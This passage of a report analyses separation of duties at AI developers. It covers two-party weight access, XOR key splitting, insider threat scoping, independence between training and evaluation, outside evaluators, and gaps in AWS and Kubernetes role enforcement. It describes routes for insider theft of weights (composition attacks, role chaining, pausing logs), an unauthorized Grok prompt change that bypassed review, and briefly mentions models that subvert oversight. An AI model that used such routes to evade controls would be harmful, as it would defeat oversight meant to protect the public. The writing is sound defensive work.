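If Ann can both request access to the weights and approve requests, she can approve her own. Two-party control on each request is enough to prevent this, and static exclusion would be stricter than necessary, as with purchase orders.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system, which the company had in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights goes through these steps:

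1. Authenticate with a physical security key.
2. Provide a justification.
3. Obtain authorization from a second party at the time of the request.

The access lasts for a limited period and then expires automatically.

The security key stops an attacker who has only Ann's password. The second person can check the justification, and investigators can compare it with what Ann did. Because the authorization has to come at the time of the request, a colleague can't give standing consent months in advance. Since the access expires, an attacker who takes over Ann's account next week won't inherit it. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of its policy versions, the company had planned these elements in October 2024 in order to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights.

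The second person approves Ann's access but not each thing she does with it. She works alone until the access expires, so the developer also needs to limit how much data can leave the network. Every exemption from two-party control also weakens the system, because it lets one person reach the weights alone. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

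Anthropic's description does not specify who the second party may be, whereas RAND wants a senior executive among those who approve a full copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one *custodian* in any dual authorization for operations on the weights. Custodians belong to the highest of five sensitivity levels, and the company vets them through background checks and interviews with them and their references.

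If Ann is dishonest, she has fewer possible accomplices when only a short list of custodians can authorize her request than when any colleague can. Custodians are also the people the company knows best.

An executive is harder to pressure than a junior colleague, but may not know whether a copy is technically necessary. That is a reason to involve executives in rare decisions, such as making a full copy, and custodians in everyday requests.

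### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not promise that these controls would stop its own most trusted staff. The company's framework for catastrophic risks, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, set the security standard that the controls were meant to satisfy, called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level 3). The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, among others. A footnote then divided insiders into two groups:

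- A *basic* insider has no access, persistent or temporary, to systems that process model weights.
- A *sophisticated* insider has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

The standard covered only basic insiders and left out insiders whom a state had compromised, so it excluded exactly the people who could use the two-party system. Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version log.

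Two-party control still hinders a sophisticated insider, because Ann can't open the weights without a colleague. But Anthropic emphasized protection against an attacker who compromises one account, a more modest aim than stopping an employee who plans a theft for months. When it announced the controls, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insider threats.

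### Administering storage and holding the keys

Someone who administers both checkpoint storage and the encryption keys can copy the files, fetch the key and decrypt the model on a computer outside the company. If the duties are separate, the storage administrator can copy every checkpoint but can't decrypt them without the key, and the key administrator can obtain the key but has no files to decrypt.

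This pair needs static exclusion. Under session exclusion, Ann could still copy the files in one session, keep them, and fetch the key in another. Requiring a second person for every action isn't practical either, since storage administrators move files and replace disks all day.

Under static exclusion, a storage administrator and a key administrator can still work together to steal the weights. The developer can make theft require three people by splitting the key between two administrators, so that neither knows all of it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this kind of "split-knowledge" mechanism as one way to enforce dual authorization.

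The simplest way to split a key uses an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. Suppose the key is 1011:

1. The system draws a random string, 0110, and gives it to Ben.
2. It computes the XOR of the key and Ben's string, which is 1101, and gives that to Cleo.
3. When both enter their strings, the system computes the XOR of 0110 and 1101, which is 1011, the original key.

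Ben's string is random, so it reveals nothing about the key. Cleo's string reveals nothing either, because every possible key would match it for some value of Ben's string. Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same. A thief now needs a storage administrator as well as both Ben and Cleo. But losing either string means losing the key and the model, so the developer needs a backup holder for each string.

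Encrypting the weights in storage doesn't protect them while the model runs. The machines that train or serve the model normally hold readable weights in memory, where administrators may be able to access them without a storage role or a key. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, and report that current commercial chips fall short of this. Until such chips exist, a developer should treat anyone who administers these machines as having both the files and the key, and require a second person for that work. The draft SL5 standard also applies a two-person rule to physical access. Only custodians may enter the hardened areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

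### Machines that another company runs

Many of the machines that hold readable weights belong to cloud providers, whose staff may not appear in the developer's access system. This arrangement led to a dispute on an online forum about whether Anthropic was keeping its word.

Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was not protected against corporate espionage teams, although it had promised strong protection against them. Copies of Claude run in many data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to take the weights, those staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

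Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections, without exception, in every environment where it deployed models, including the clouds. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the threat was out of scope because of the May 2025 change to the insider footnote. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would agree to it.

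The disagreement was about the meaning of "insider". Habryka and the people he consulted took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with *authorized* access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. Habryka pointed out that a data center manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorized to see the weights would then no longer count as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would again cover that threat, which was the original problem.

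Habryka's argument is stronger. On the broad reading, the standard leaves out many of the people who could physically reach the weights. On the narrow reading, Anthropic had to be secure against them, and outsiders can't check whether it was. Karnofsky didn't concede the point, but said he would push for the next version to be clearer. The practical risk may still be small. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year, and did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

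A cloud provider's staff administer storage and machines for the developer, but the developer cannot assign or remove their roles. For separation of duty, what these staff can do matters more than whether they are "insiders". The developer can keep the encryption keys away from them, and should include them when it works out the smallest number of people who could together obtain a readable copy of the weights.

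Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. This version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The recommendations go much further on insiders. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so stopping sophisticated insiders remains an aspiration.

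### Granting access and using it

An access administrator decides who holds which role. If Ann has this duty and also works with the weights, she can make herself a key administrator, fetch a key, and remove the role before anyone notices. Holding both duties lets her bypass every other separation, so static exclusion should prevent anyone who can assign roles from holding a role that gives access to the weights.

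Static exclusion isn't enough here, because Ann could assign the role to an accomplice or to a second account opened under an invented name. Identity management, which NIST lists alongside access control as a way to enforce AC-5, should catch the invented name. The developer should also require a second person to approve each assignment of a sensitive role and each change to the constraints, since Ann could otherwise delete the constraint that restricts her.

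Anyone who can change the access system's code can make it approve any request. For code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change, and a designated team to own the critical parts. Engineers who maintain the access system are in effect access administrators, and the developer should list them as such, whatever their job titles.

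Separation of duty is harder to apply to senior executives, because a chief executive who holds no sensitive role may still be able to order an access administrator to grant one. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations call for controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". A two-person approval rule does little against a chief executive if both approvers report to that person and fear for their jobs. One of the two could instead report to the board.

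### Administering the logs

Somebody who administers the logs and has any other privileged duty could misuse that duty and then delete the evidence. NIST names only the combination of administering logs and administering access control, but the same reasoning applies to other privileged duties. For example, a storage administrator who copies a checkpoint or a key administrator who fetches a key might want to delete the log entry this creates.

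Static exclusion helps here and restricts few people, since a developer needs few log administrators. Session exclusion doesn't help, because someone who copies the weights in one session can delete the log entry in the next. The rule should cover anyone who can change or delete entries or choose what the system records. Otherwise, Ann could switch off logging for one storage system, copy a checkpoint, and switch logging back on without deleting anything. People who only read the logs don't need the same restriction, and it helps if many people read them.

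Central logging makes this separation more important. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. A storage administrator will find it much harder to hide a theft from a central log than from a local one, but the few people who administer the central log could hide almost anything. The developer can reduce this risk by sending every entry to two systems with different administrators and regularly comparing the copies, so that a deletion from one shows up as a difference.

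### Launching training jobs and administering storage

A training job has to read and write its own checkpoints, so a Trainer's code handles unencrypted weights. A Trainer who is sometimes on call for storage can also copy any encrypted checkpoint.

Session exclusion deals with mistakes and malicious code. Whether it also stops a dishonest engineer depends on how the developer hands out keys. Suppose every training job receives a key that opens all checkpoints. Ann could then get a model that she has no permission to see:

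1. As a storage administrator, she copies another team's encrypted checkpoint into the directory for her own training run.
2. She logs out, logs in again as a Trainer and launches a job.
3. The job decrypts the checkpoint as if it were one of its own, and Ann's code has the readable weights.

Ann never had both roles active at once and never asked anyone for access. Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of theft a *composition attack*, in which someone combines individually permitted operations, and note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

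The developer can close this route by giving each run its own key and releasing that key only to the run's own jobs, so that the copied checkpoint stays unreadable. Session exclusion is then enough for this pair. If the developer can't manage separate keys, it should use static exclusion, even though that needs more people.

The draft SL5 standard goes further by requiring training that uses protected weights to happen in isolated *weight enclaves*. The enclaves ban interactive coding and run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. An employee couldn't run a program to send the weights elsewhere unless it had passed the tests. These restrictions would slow research, which is partly why Thiergart and colleagues let AI-written experiments run outside the enclaves.

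Some pairs of duties don't need a separation rule. A Trainer may also request direct access to weights, for instance to study how a model works internally, because two-party control already applies to each request and a ban would keep researchers from examining their own models.

### The theft at Google

An employee can steal valuable AI technology without combining any of these duties, as former Google software engineer Linwei Ding did. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware between them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Over the same period, Ding was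 discussing a job as chief technology officer at one Chinese company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade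 secrets* (2026). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) as $25,000. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Separating the five pairs of duties would not have stopped this theft. In the published account, an engineer misused the access that came with the job, and no step required a second privileged duty. Two-party control on reading the documents would hardly have been workable, because engineers need to consult such pages constantly. More than 2,000 pages in a year is also only about six a day, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary reading.

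Requiring a colleague's authorization for every transfer to storage outside the company might have helped, because Ding would have had to explain why chip documents belonged in a personal account. The rule would not have covered photographs of a screen or what an engineer remembered. It should work better for weights, because nobody can memorize or photograph a terabyte file.

### The rules together

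The administrative pairs that need static exclusion fit into a single constraint:

smer({Storage Administrator, Key Administrator, Access Administrator, Log Administrator}, 2)

Nobody may hold two of these four roles. With two people in each role to cover absences, the developer needs eight administrators. People who may request access to the weights should not hold the Key, Access or Log Administrator roles, which requires three more constraints, each on a pair of roles. They may be Storage Administrators under the conditions in the table.

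| Duties | What one holder of both could do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting and approving weight access | Approve their own request | A second person for each request |
| Administering storage and holding encryption keys | Copy the encrypted files and decrypt them | Static exclusion |
| Granting access and using it | Give themselves any role they want | Static exclusion, and a second person for each sensitive assignment |
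| Administering logs and any other privileged duty | Misuse the other duty and delete the record | Static exclusion |
| Launching training jobs and administering storage | Read another team's checkpoint through their own job | Session exclusion if each run has its own key, otherwise static exclusion |
| Launching training jobs and requesting weight access | Nothing that a second person has not authorized | None |

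## Which duties to separate between training, evaluation and release

A developer can keep its weights secure and still release a dangerous model if the people who judge the model have a reason to pass it. Their independence depends on how the developer separates six pairs of duties. Training and evaluation are the hardest pair to decide on, because there are good arguments for letting the same people do both.

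### Training and evaluating

The people who train a model know it best, and evaluators often have to do some training themselves. An evaluation for dangerous abilities has to find out what the model could do for a determined user, which ordinary questions may not reveal. Testers therefore try many prompts, give the model tools, allow it several attempts and fine-tune it on similar tasks, which they call *elicitation*. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, seven of the twelve developers with published safety policies planned to elicit a model's full abilities.

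Elicitation can change a result a great deal. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will record a success rate of 5%, while a tester who allows ten and counts a success if any of them works will record about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as allowing multiple attempts, although it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. People who train models might have noticed the omission sooner.

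But the same freedom would let Ann pass her own model without falsifying anything. She could allow one attempt instead of ten, or stop fine-tuning while the score was still comfortable, and believe she was being reasonable. Elicitation has no natural end, so nobody could tell from the log that she had stopped early. She would also have the same blind spots in evaluation as in training. If it never occurred to her that the model might deceive its users, she would not have trained it against deception and would not test for it.

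Static exclusion would remove this conflict of interest, but the developer would need two separate groups who can fine-tune frontier models. The evaluators would also fall out of practice with the methods they need, because they could not train anything. Per-checkpoint separation is less restrictive because it bars Ben only from evaluating models he trained. Taken literally, though, it would disqualify him as soon as he fine-tuned the model he was testing.

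### A copy that nobody can release

The developer can solve this by giving Ben his own copy of Ann's checkpoint to fine-tune. Lineage runs only from a checkpoint to its descendants, so Ben can still evaluate the original because fine-tuning the copy doesn't make him one of its trainers.

The developer also has to mark the copy as test-only and make the approval system reject any checkpoint that is marked or descends from a marked one. Otherwise somebody might notice that Ben's copy is better at programming than the original and propose releasing it.

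Tests on the fine-tuned copy show what the model can do when somebody, such as a thief who fine-tunes stolen weights, tries hard. They don't show how the released model will behave, because fine-tuning changes behavior. Ben has to test honesty, refusals and safeguards on the unaltered release candidate.

Ben gains nothing from a low score, but he may run out of time or ideas before Ann would. Ann can help him without judging her own work. She tunes a copy of the model in her own way, Ben reviews what she did and makes his own attempts, and the release decision uses the more worrying of the two results. Her work can then raise the estimate of the danger but can't lower it.

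A copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests would be more useful to a thief than the original, so it needs at least the same protection, and Ben should delete it after the tests. If he discovers a useful training method along the way and Ann adopts it, he has contributed to her next model and should evaluate a different model.

With these conditions, the compromise seems better than either extreme because evaluators can do the training their job requires, and trainers can contribute what they know but can't decide whether their own model passes.

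### The precedent from banking

Banks have long had a similar problem with the statistical models they use to value investments or measure risk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, the staff who validated (checked) a model were generally not to be responsible for developing or using it, and were to have no stake in the outcome. But it allowed developers to do some of the validation work, where they could do it best, as long as an independent party critically reviewed that work and did further checks. Ann's help with Ben's evaluation follows the same pattern.

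In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced this with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps "effective challenge", criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organization to get things changed. It also warns that development and validation groups may have conflicting incentives. But it no longer describes validators as separate staff, and it ties the quality of validation to the rigor of the review rather than to how the bank organizes it.

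The new version gives only weak support to developers who would rather not separate trainers from evaluators. The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance as too novel, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance.

Banks can also compare a model's predictions with what happened, which AI developers mostly can't do. If a bank's validators are too lenient about a model that predicts loan losses, the bank will eventually find out from its actual losses. If evaluators wrongly conclude that an AI model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might never discover the error, or might discover it only after a catastrophe. A developer has less chance to learn from lenient evaluations, so it has more reason than a bank to insist on independent evaluators.

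### Secret test questions

Suppose Ann chooses the training data and also keeps the secret evaluation questions. She could train the model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the results would then measure memorization.

If the questions measure a dangerous ability, a model that has memorized the answers will look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may lose time on unnecessary precautions. If they measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth, the model will look safer than it is. Ann therefore has a motive to leak questions that test refusal or truthfulness.

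The roles of keeping evaluation questions and working on training data need static exclusion. Session exclusion and per-checkpoint separation don't work for this pair, because a person who has read the questions still remembers them after logging out and when the next model comes along. Anyone who has read a set of questions should stay away from training data until the developer retires the set, even after giving up the role of keeping it.

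Scores reveal information about the test questions too. If Ann can submit a hundred versions of a model and see the score of each, she can pick the version that happens to suit the questions without reading them. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models described a way to limit this. A group outside the development team ran the tests used for governance decisions, kept the test data strictly separate, and passed only high-level findings back to the people training the model.

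Somebody still has to search the training data for copies of the evaluation questions. The person who keeps the questions can do this, since reading the data is harmless as long as the reader has no say in what goes into it.

### Approving a release

Training and approving need static separation, meaning that no one may hold both roles. If the rule only barred people from approving checkpoints they had trained, two Trainers could still trade lenient approvals. The developer should also record who trained each checkpoint, so that someone who changes teams while one of their models is awaiting approval cannot approve it.

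Letting the same person evaluate and approve a model is a milder conflict, but it lets that person decide which results count. If a noisy test wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in ten, someone who can run it ten times and submit a single result has a 65% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The log should therefore record every run, and a different person should read it and ask why any runs failed.

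Evaluation and release approval only need to be separated per checkpoint, so that whoever approves a model is not the person who evaluated it. An evaluator may still approve models that others have evaluated, and their experience will help them see weaknesses in the tests. Two evaluators could approve each other's models as a favor, but they have less reason to than two trainers, because neither of them built the models.

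The same person can hold the approving and deploying roles, as long as session exclusion prevents them from using both in the same session. Evaluating and deploying need no separation rule, because the serving machines reject unapproved checkpoints.

### Changing a model that is already in service

Matching a model's hash to its approval proves only that the weights are the approved ones. The model's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions the developer places before each user's message. Anyone who can edit the prompt can alter what millions of people read without changing the weights.

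In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies and circumvented its existing review of prompt changes. It promised additional checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, as well as round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts.

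According to xAI, one person got around its existing review requirement. Its new promise is therefore useful only if the software blocks unreviewed changes. Publishing the prompts also lets outsiders notice changes that insiders missed, but only if the published prompts are the ones in use.

A developer can require a second person to approve each change to any setting that affects a model in service before the change takes effect. Under this two-party control, two Deployers may review each other's work.

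Some safeguards are outside the model, such as Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. An engineer who maintains a classifier hears from customers whose harmless requests it blocked, and may loosen it in response. If the same engineer also approves releases, they can certify that their own classifier is strict enough.

Per-checkpoint separation works badly for safeguards because one classifier may guard many models, which would make its maintainers ineligible to approve almost any of them. Static exclusion has nearly the same effect and is simpler. The maintainers should still advise the Approver, and people who didn't build the safeguards should test them by trying to break them. Anthropic plans to improve its internal attack team until the team finds more weaknesses than all the participants in its public bounty program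 combined.

### Who decides at three developers

Frontier developers describe their release process in published policies, which name the people or bodies with each duty.

| Developer | Who evaluates | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who also draft the risk assessment | Other staff, and usually outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
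| OpenAI | Staff, with some outside testers | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Company leadership, which a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind | The development team, and a separate group for governance tests | Staff who write the case for the model's safety | Internal governance councils |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on each Risk Report, a regular assessment of the company's models, and on any deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing the risks of Anthropic's models with those that other developers' models already pose.

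The officer who approves deployments at Anthropic also receives reports that the company has broken its policy. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff report to other people, including an executive who does not answer to the officer. A report about the officer's conduct goes to at least one board member.

The policy's conflict-of-interest rules apply to outside reviewers. Its main text does not bar people who trained a model from assessing or approving it. In October 2024 the company gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, so the policy evidently allowed a leader of the company's research to approve the results.

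Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and its later governance framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may reverse it. These rules separate advising from deciding, but they do not bar a model's trainers from evaluating it.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels may go on general release only after a corporate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. Google DeepMind also describes a separate group that runs governance tests in its accounts of how it tested its models, but the framework does not require one.

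At all three companies, the evaluators and the final decision makers are usually different people, but mostly by custom. The decision makers are a small group of executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. They don't always favor release. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the same executives could end such a pause.

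### Evaluators from outside

Separating roles within a company does not make its evaluators fully independent, because they still depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR.

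Many companies require their board to approve the dismissal of the head of internal audit. An AI developer could give the same protection to the people who lead its evaluations. It could also bring in outside evaluators.

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team of six METR researchers would receive access similar to that of employees. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Evaluators should also hold no equity in the company they assess.

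METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. An evaluator who worked for Anthropic would have found it harder to publish that disagreement.

However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and list what it could not discuss.

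Anthropic also has some control over when its own policy requires an outside review. It does so if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress.

On November 10, 2026, the company declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model probably had not met it. Both statements can be true, but they show how much depends on the company's judgment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial remedy because it can request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers.

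OpenAI began a more limited program in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the resolution of disputes. Each assessor has a defined task:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
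- Staff from Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce's task comes close to the independent review that the 2011 bank guidance required when developers had done some of the validation themselves.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers access similar to what employees have. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the program fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. However, Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at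 least judge how much its findings cover.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it is a poor reason to delay a finding that a model should not go on sale next week.

Outside testers used to receive only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. A developer should therefore require an evaluation and an approval before internal use too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's review process for that stage.

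None of these outside evaluators can stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators' work may not amount to much if developers give it little weight. Under a separation policy, an outside evaluator adds to the number of people a release requires only if the approval system blocks the release until that evaluator's record is in place. A developer could build this into its four-role system by reserving one evaluation for someone it does not employ. A developer unwilling to give an outsider a veto could require only that the outsider's report be on file before the Approver signs, whatever the report concludes.

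### What four legal instruments require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes furthest on internal independence. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code requires signatories to assign an executive to support and monitor the management of the most serious risks, who may not also be responsible for core business such as research or product development. This is a static exclusion, so a developer whose head of research also ran its safety policy would have to give the monitoring duty to somebody else.

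The code also requires independent outside evaluations of a model, with two main exceptions. A developer may skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as quoted in METR's comparison of policies. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not prescribe who may evaluate or approve a model. A developer would therefore have a legal duty under SB 53 to separate these roles only if it wrote such a rule into its framework. The law helps evaluators more directly than a separation rule would, by protecting employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation when they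 report a serious danger to the authorities.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Like SB 53, the act does not require an outside audit.

The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own separation rules only if the company has written them down and kept a record of who did what.

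A federal law might eventually go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at frontier developers. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which the legislation would also bind.

### A rule for each pair

A developer can enforce the static rules with three constraints on pairs of roles. Nobody may be both a Trainer and an Approver, a Trainer and a keeper of test questions, or a safeguard engineer and an Approver. With only these constraints, two people could complete a release, because Ann could train a model and Ben could evaluate, approve and deploy it. Barring anyone who evaluates a checkpoint from approving it raises the minimum to three people, as the three-person policy requires.

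| Duties | Error or abuse | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluating | Trainers stop testing too early, or overlook in the tests what they overlooked in training | Per-checkpoint separation, with a test-only copy for evaluators to fine-tune |
| Training and approving | Trainers pass their own models, or each other's | Static exclusion, plus a record of who trained each checkpoint |
| Evaluating and approving | An evaluator counts only the tests that the model passed | Per-checkpoint separation |
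| Approving and deploying | An attacker uses one stolen session to approve and release a model | Session exclusion, plus a second person for each change to a model in service |
| Choosing training data and keeping secret test questions | The model learns the answers, and may look safer than it is | Static exclusion, until the developer retires the questions |
| Maintaining safeguards and approving release | An engineer loosens a safeguard and certifies it as adequate | Static exclusion |
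| Evaluating and deploying | Nothing, as long as the serving machines refuse unapproved checkpoints | None |

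## How the constraints are enforced in access systems, and how they fail

A rule that nobody may be both a Trainer and an Approver works only if some program blocks the combination. A developer's systems can check its rules when an administrator assigns a role, when a user activates it, when somebody approves a request, and when a checkpoint goes through the release pipeline, the programs that move it from storage to the machines that serve users.

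| Moment | Rule it can enforce | Information the check needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role assignment | Static exclusion, role cardinality | The person's other roles, including inherited ones, and the number of people in the new role | Permissions from outside roles, and steps the person performed in an earlier job |
| Role activation | Session exclusion | The roles active in this session, or in all of the user's sessions | What the same person does in a later session |
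| Approval of a request | Two-party control | Who asked and who approved | Whether the approver read the request, and what the requester does with the access |
| Release pipeline | Per-checkpoint separation | The checkpoint's hash, its lineage and the log of who did what | Contributors missing from the log, and weights that leave by another route |

Suppose again that Ann trains a checkpoint, moves to another team and becomes an Approver. The assignment and activation checks each find only one role. If Ben requests the release and Ann approves it, the approval check finds two different people. Only the pipeline can refuse Ann, because its log links her name to that checkpoint's hash. But the pipeline doesn't stop her from copying the weights, which doesn't require a release. A developer therefore needs all four checks, and most access products supply only one or two.

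### Roles in AWS and Kubernetes

AWS (Amazon's cloud service) and Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines) have no built-in rule that makes two roles mutually exclusive.

According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions are "purely additive", and no rule can deny anything. If an administrator gives Ann a Trainer role in March and an Approver role in June, she has both sets of permissions from June on, without activating either. Kubernetes stops most users from creating a role with more permissions than they have, but that doesn't restrict which roles an administrator may combine.

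According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS allows a request if a policy attached to either the user or the resource allows it, unless any policy explicitly denies it. Other policies set the maximum permissions a user can have, whatever else the user is granted. An administrator can use explicit denials and these maximums to keep a given role from accessing the checkpoints, but neither limits how many roles one person may use.

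AWS comes closer to session exclusion. When a user switches to a role, the role's permissions replace the user's own, so only one set is active at a time, according to AWS's *Switch from a user to an IAM role (console)*. This is the one-role-at-a-time design that the *Critique* favored. But the limit applies only within a session. A user can sign in to as many as five identities in one browser, so Ann could have a Trainer session and an Approver session open side by side.

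An administrator could try to imitate static exclusion by denying every Trainer the right to switch to the Approver role. This works in the AWS web console, which always checks a switch against the user's original credentials. Outside the console, a user can take on one role and then use that role's credentials to take on another. AWS doesn't evaluate the policies attached to the user's own account for the second switch. If Ann may switch to a Helper role, and Helper may switch to Approver, the denial on her account doesn't stop her from becoming an Approver. The developer therefore has to check which roles lead to Approver, as well as which people may switch to it directly.

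### Products that check assignments

Because the platforms themselves don't exclude roles, developers usually have to put the rule in a separate program that decides who gets which role.

Apache Casbin, an open-source access control library, comes closest to the static rules in this report. Casbin's *Model Syntax* lists four kinds of constraint:

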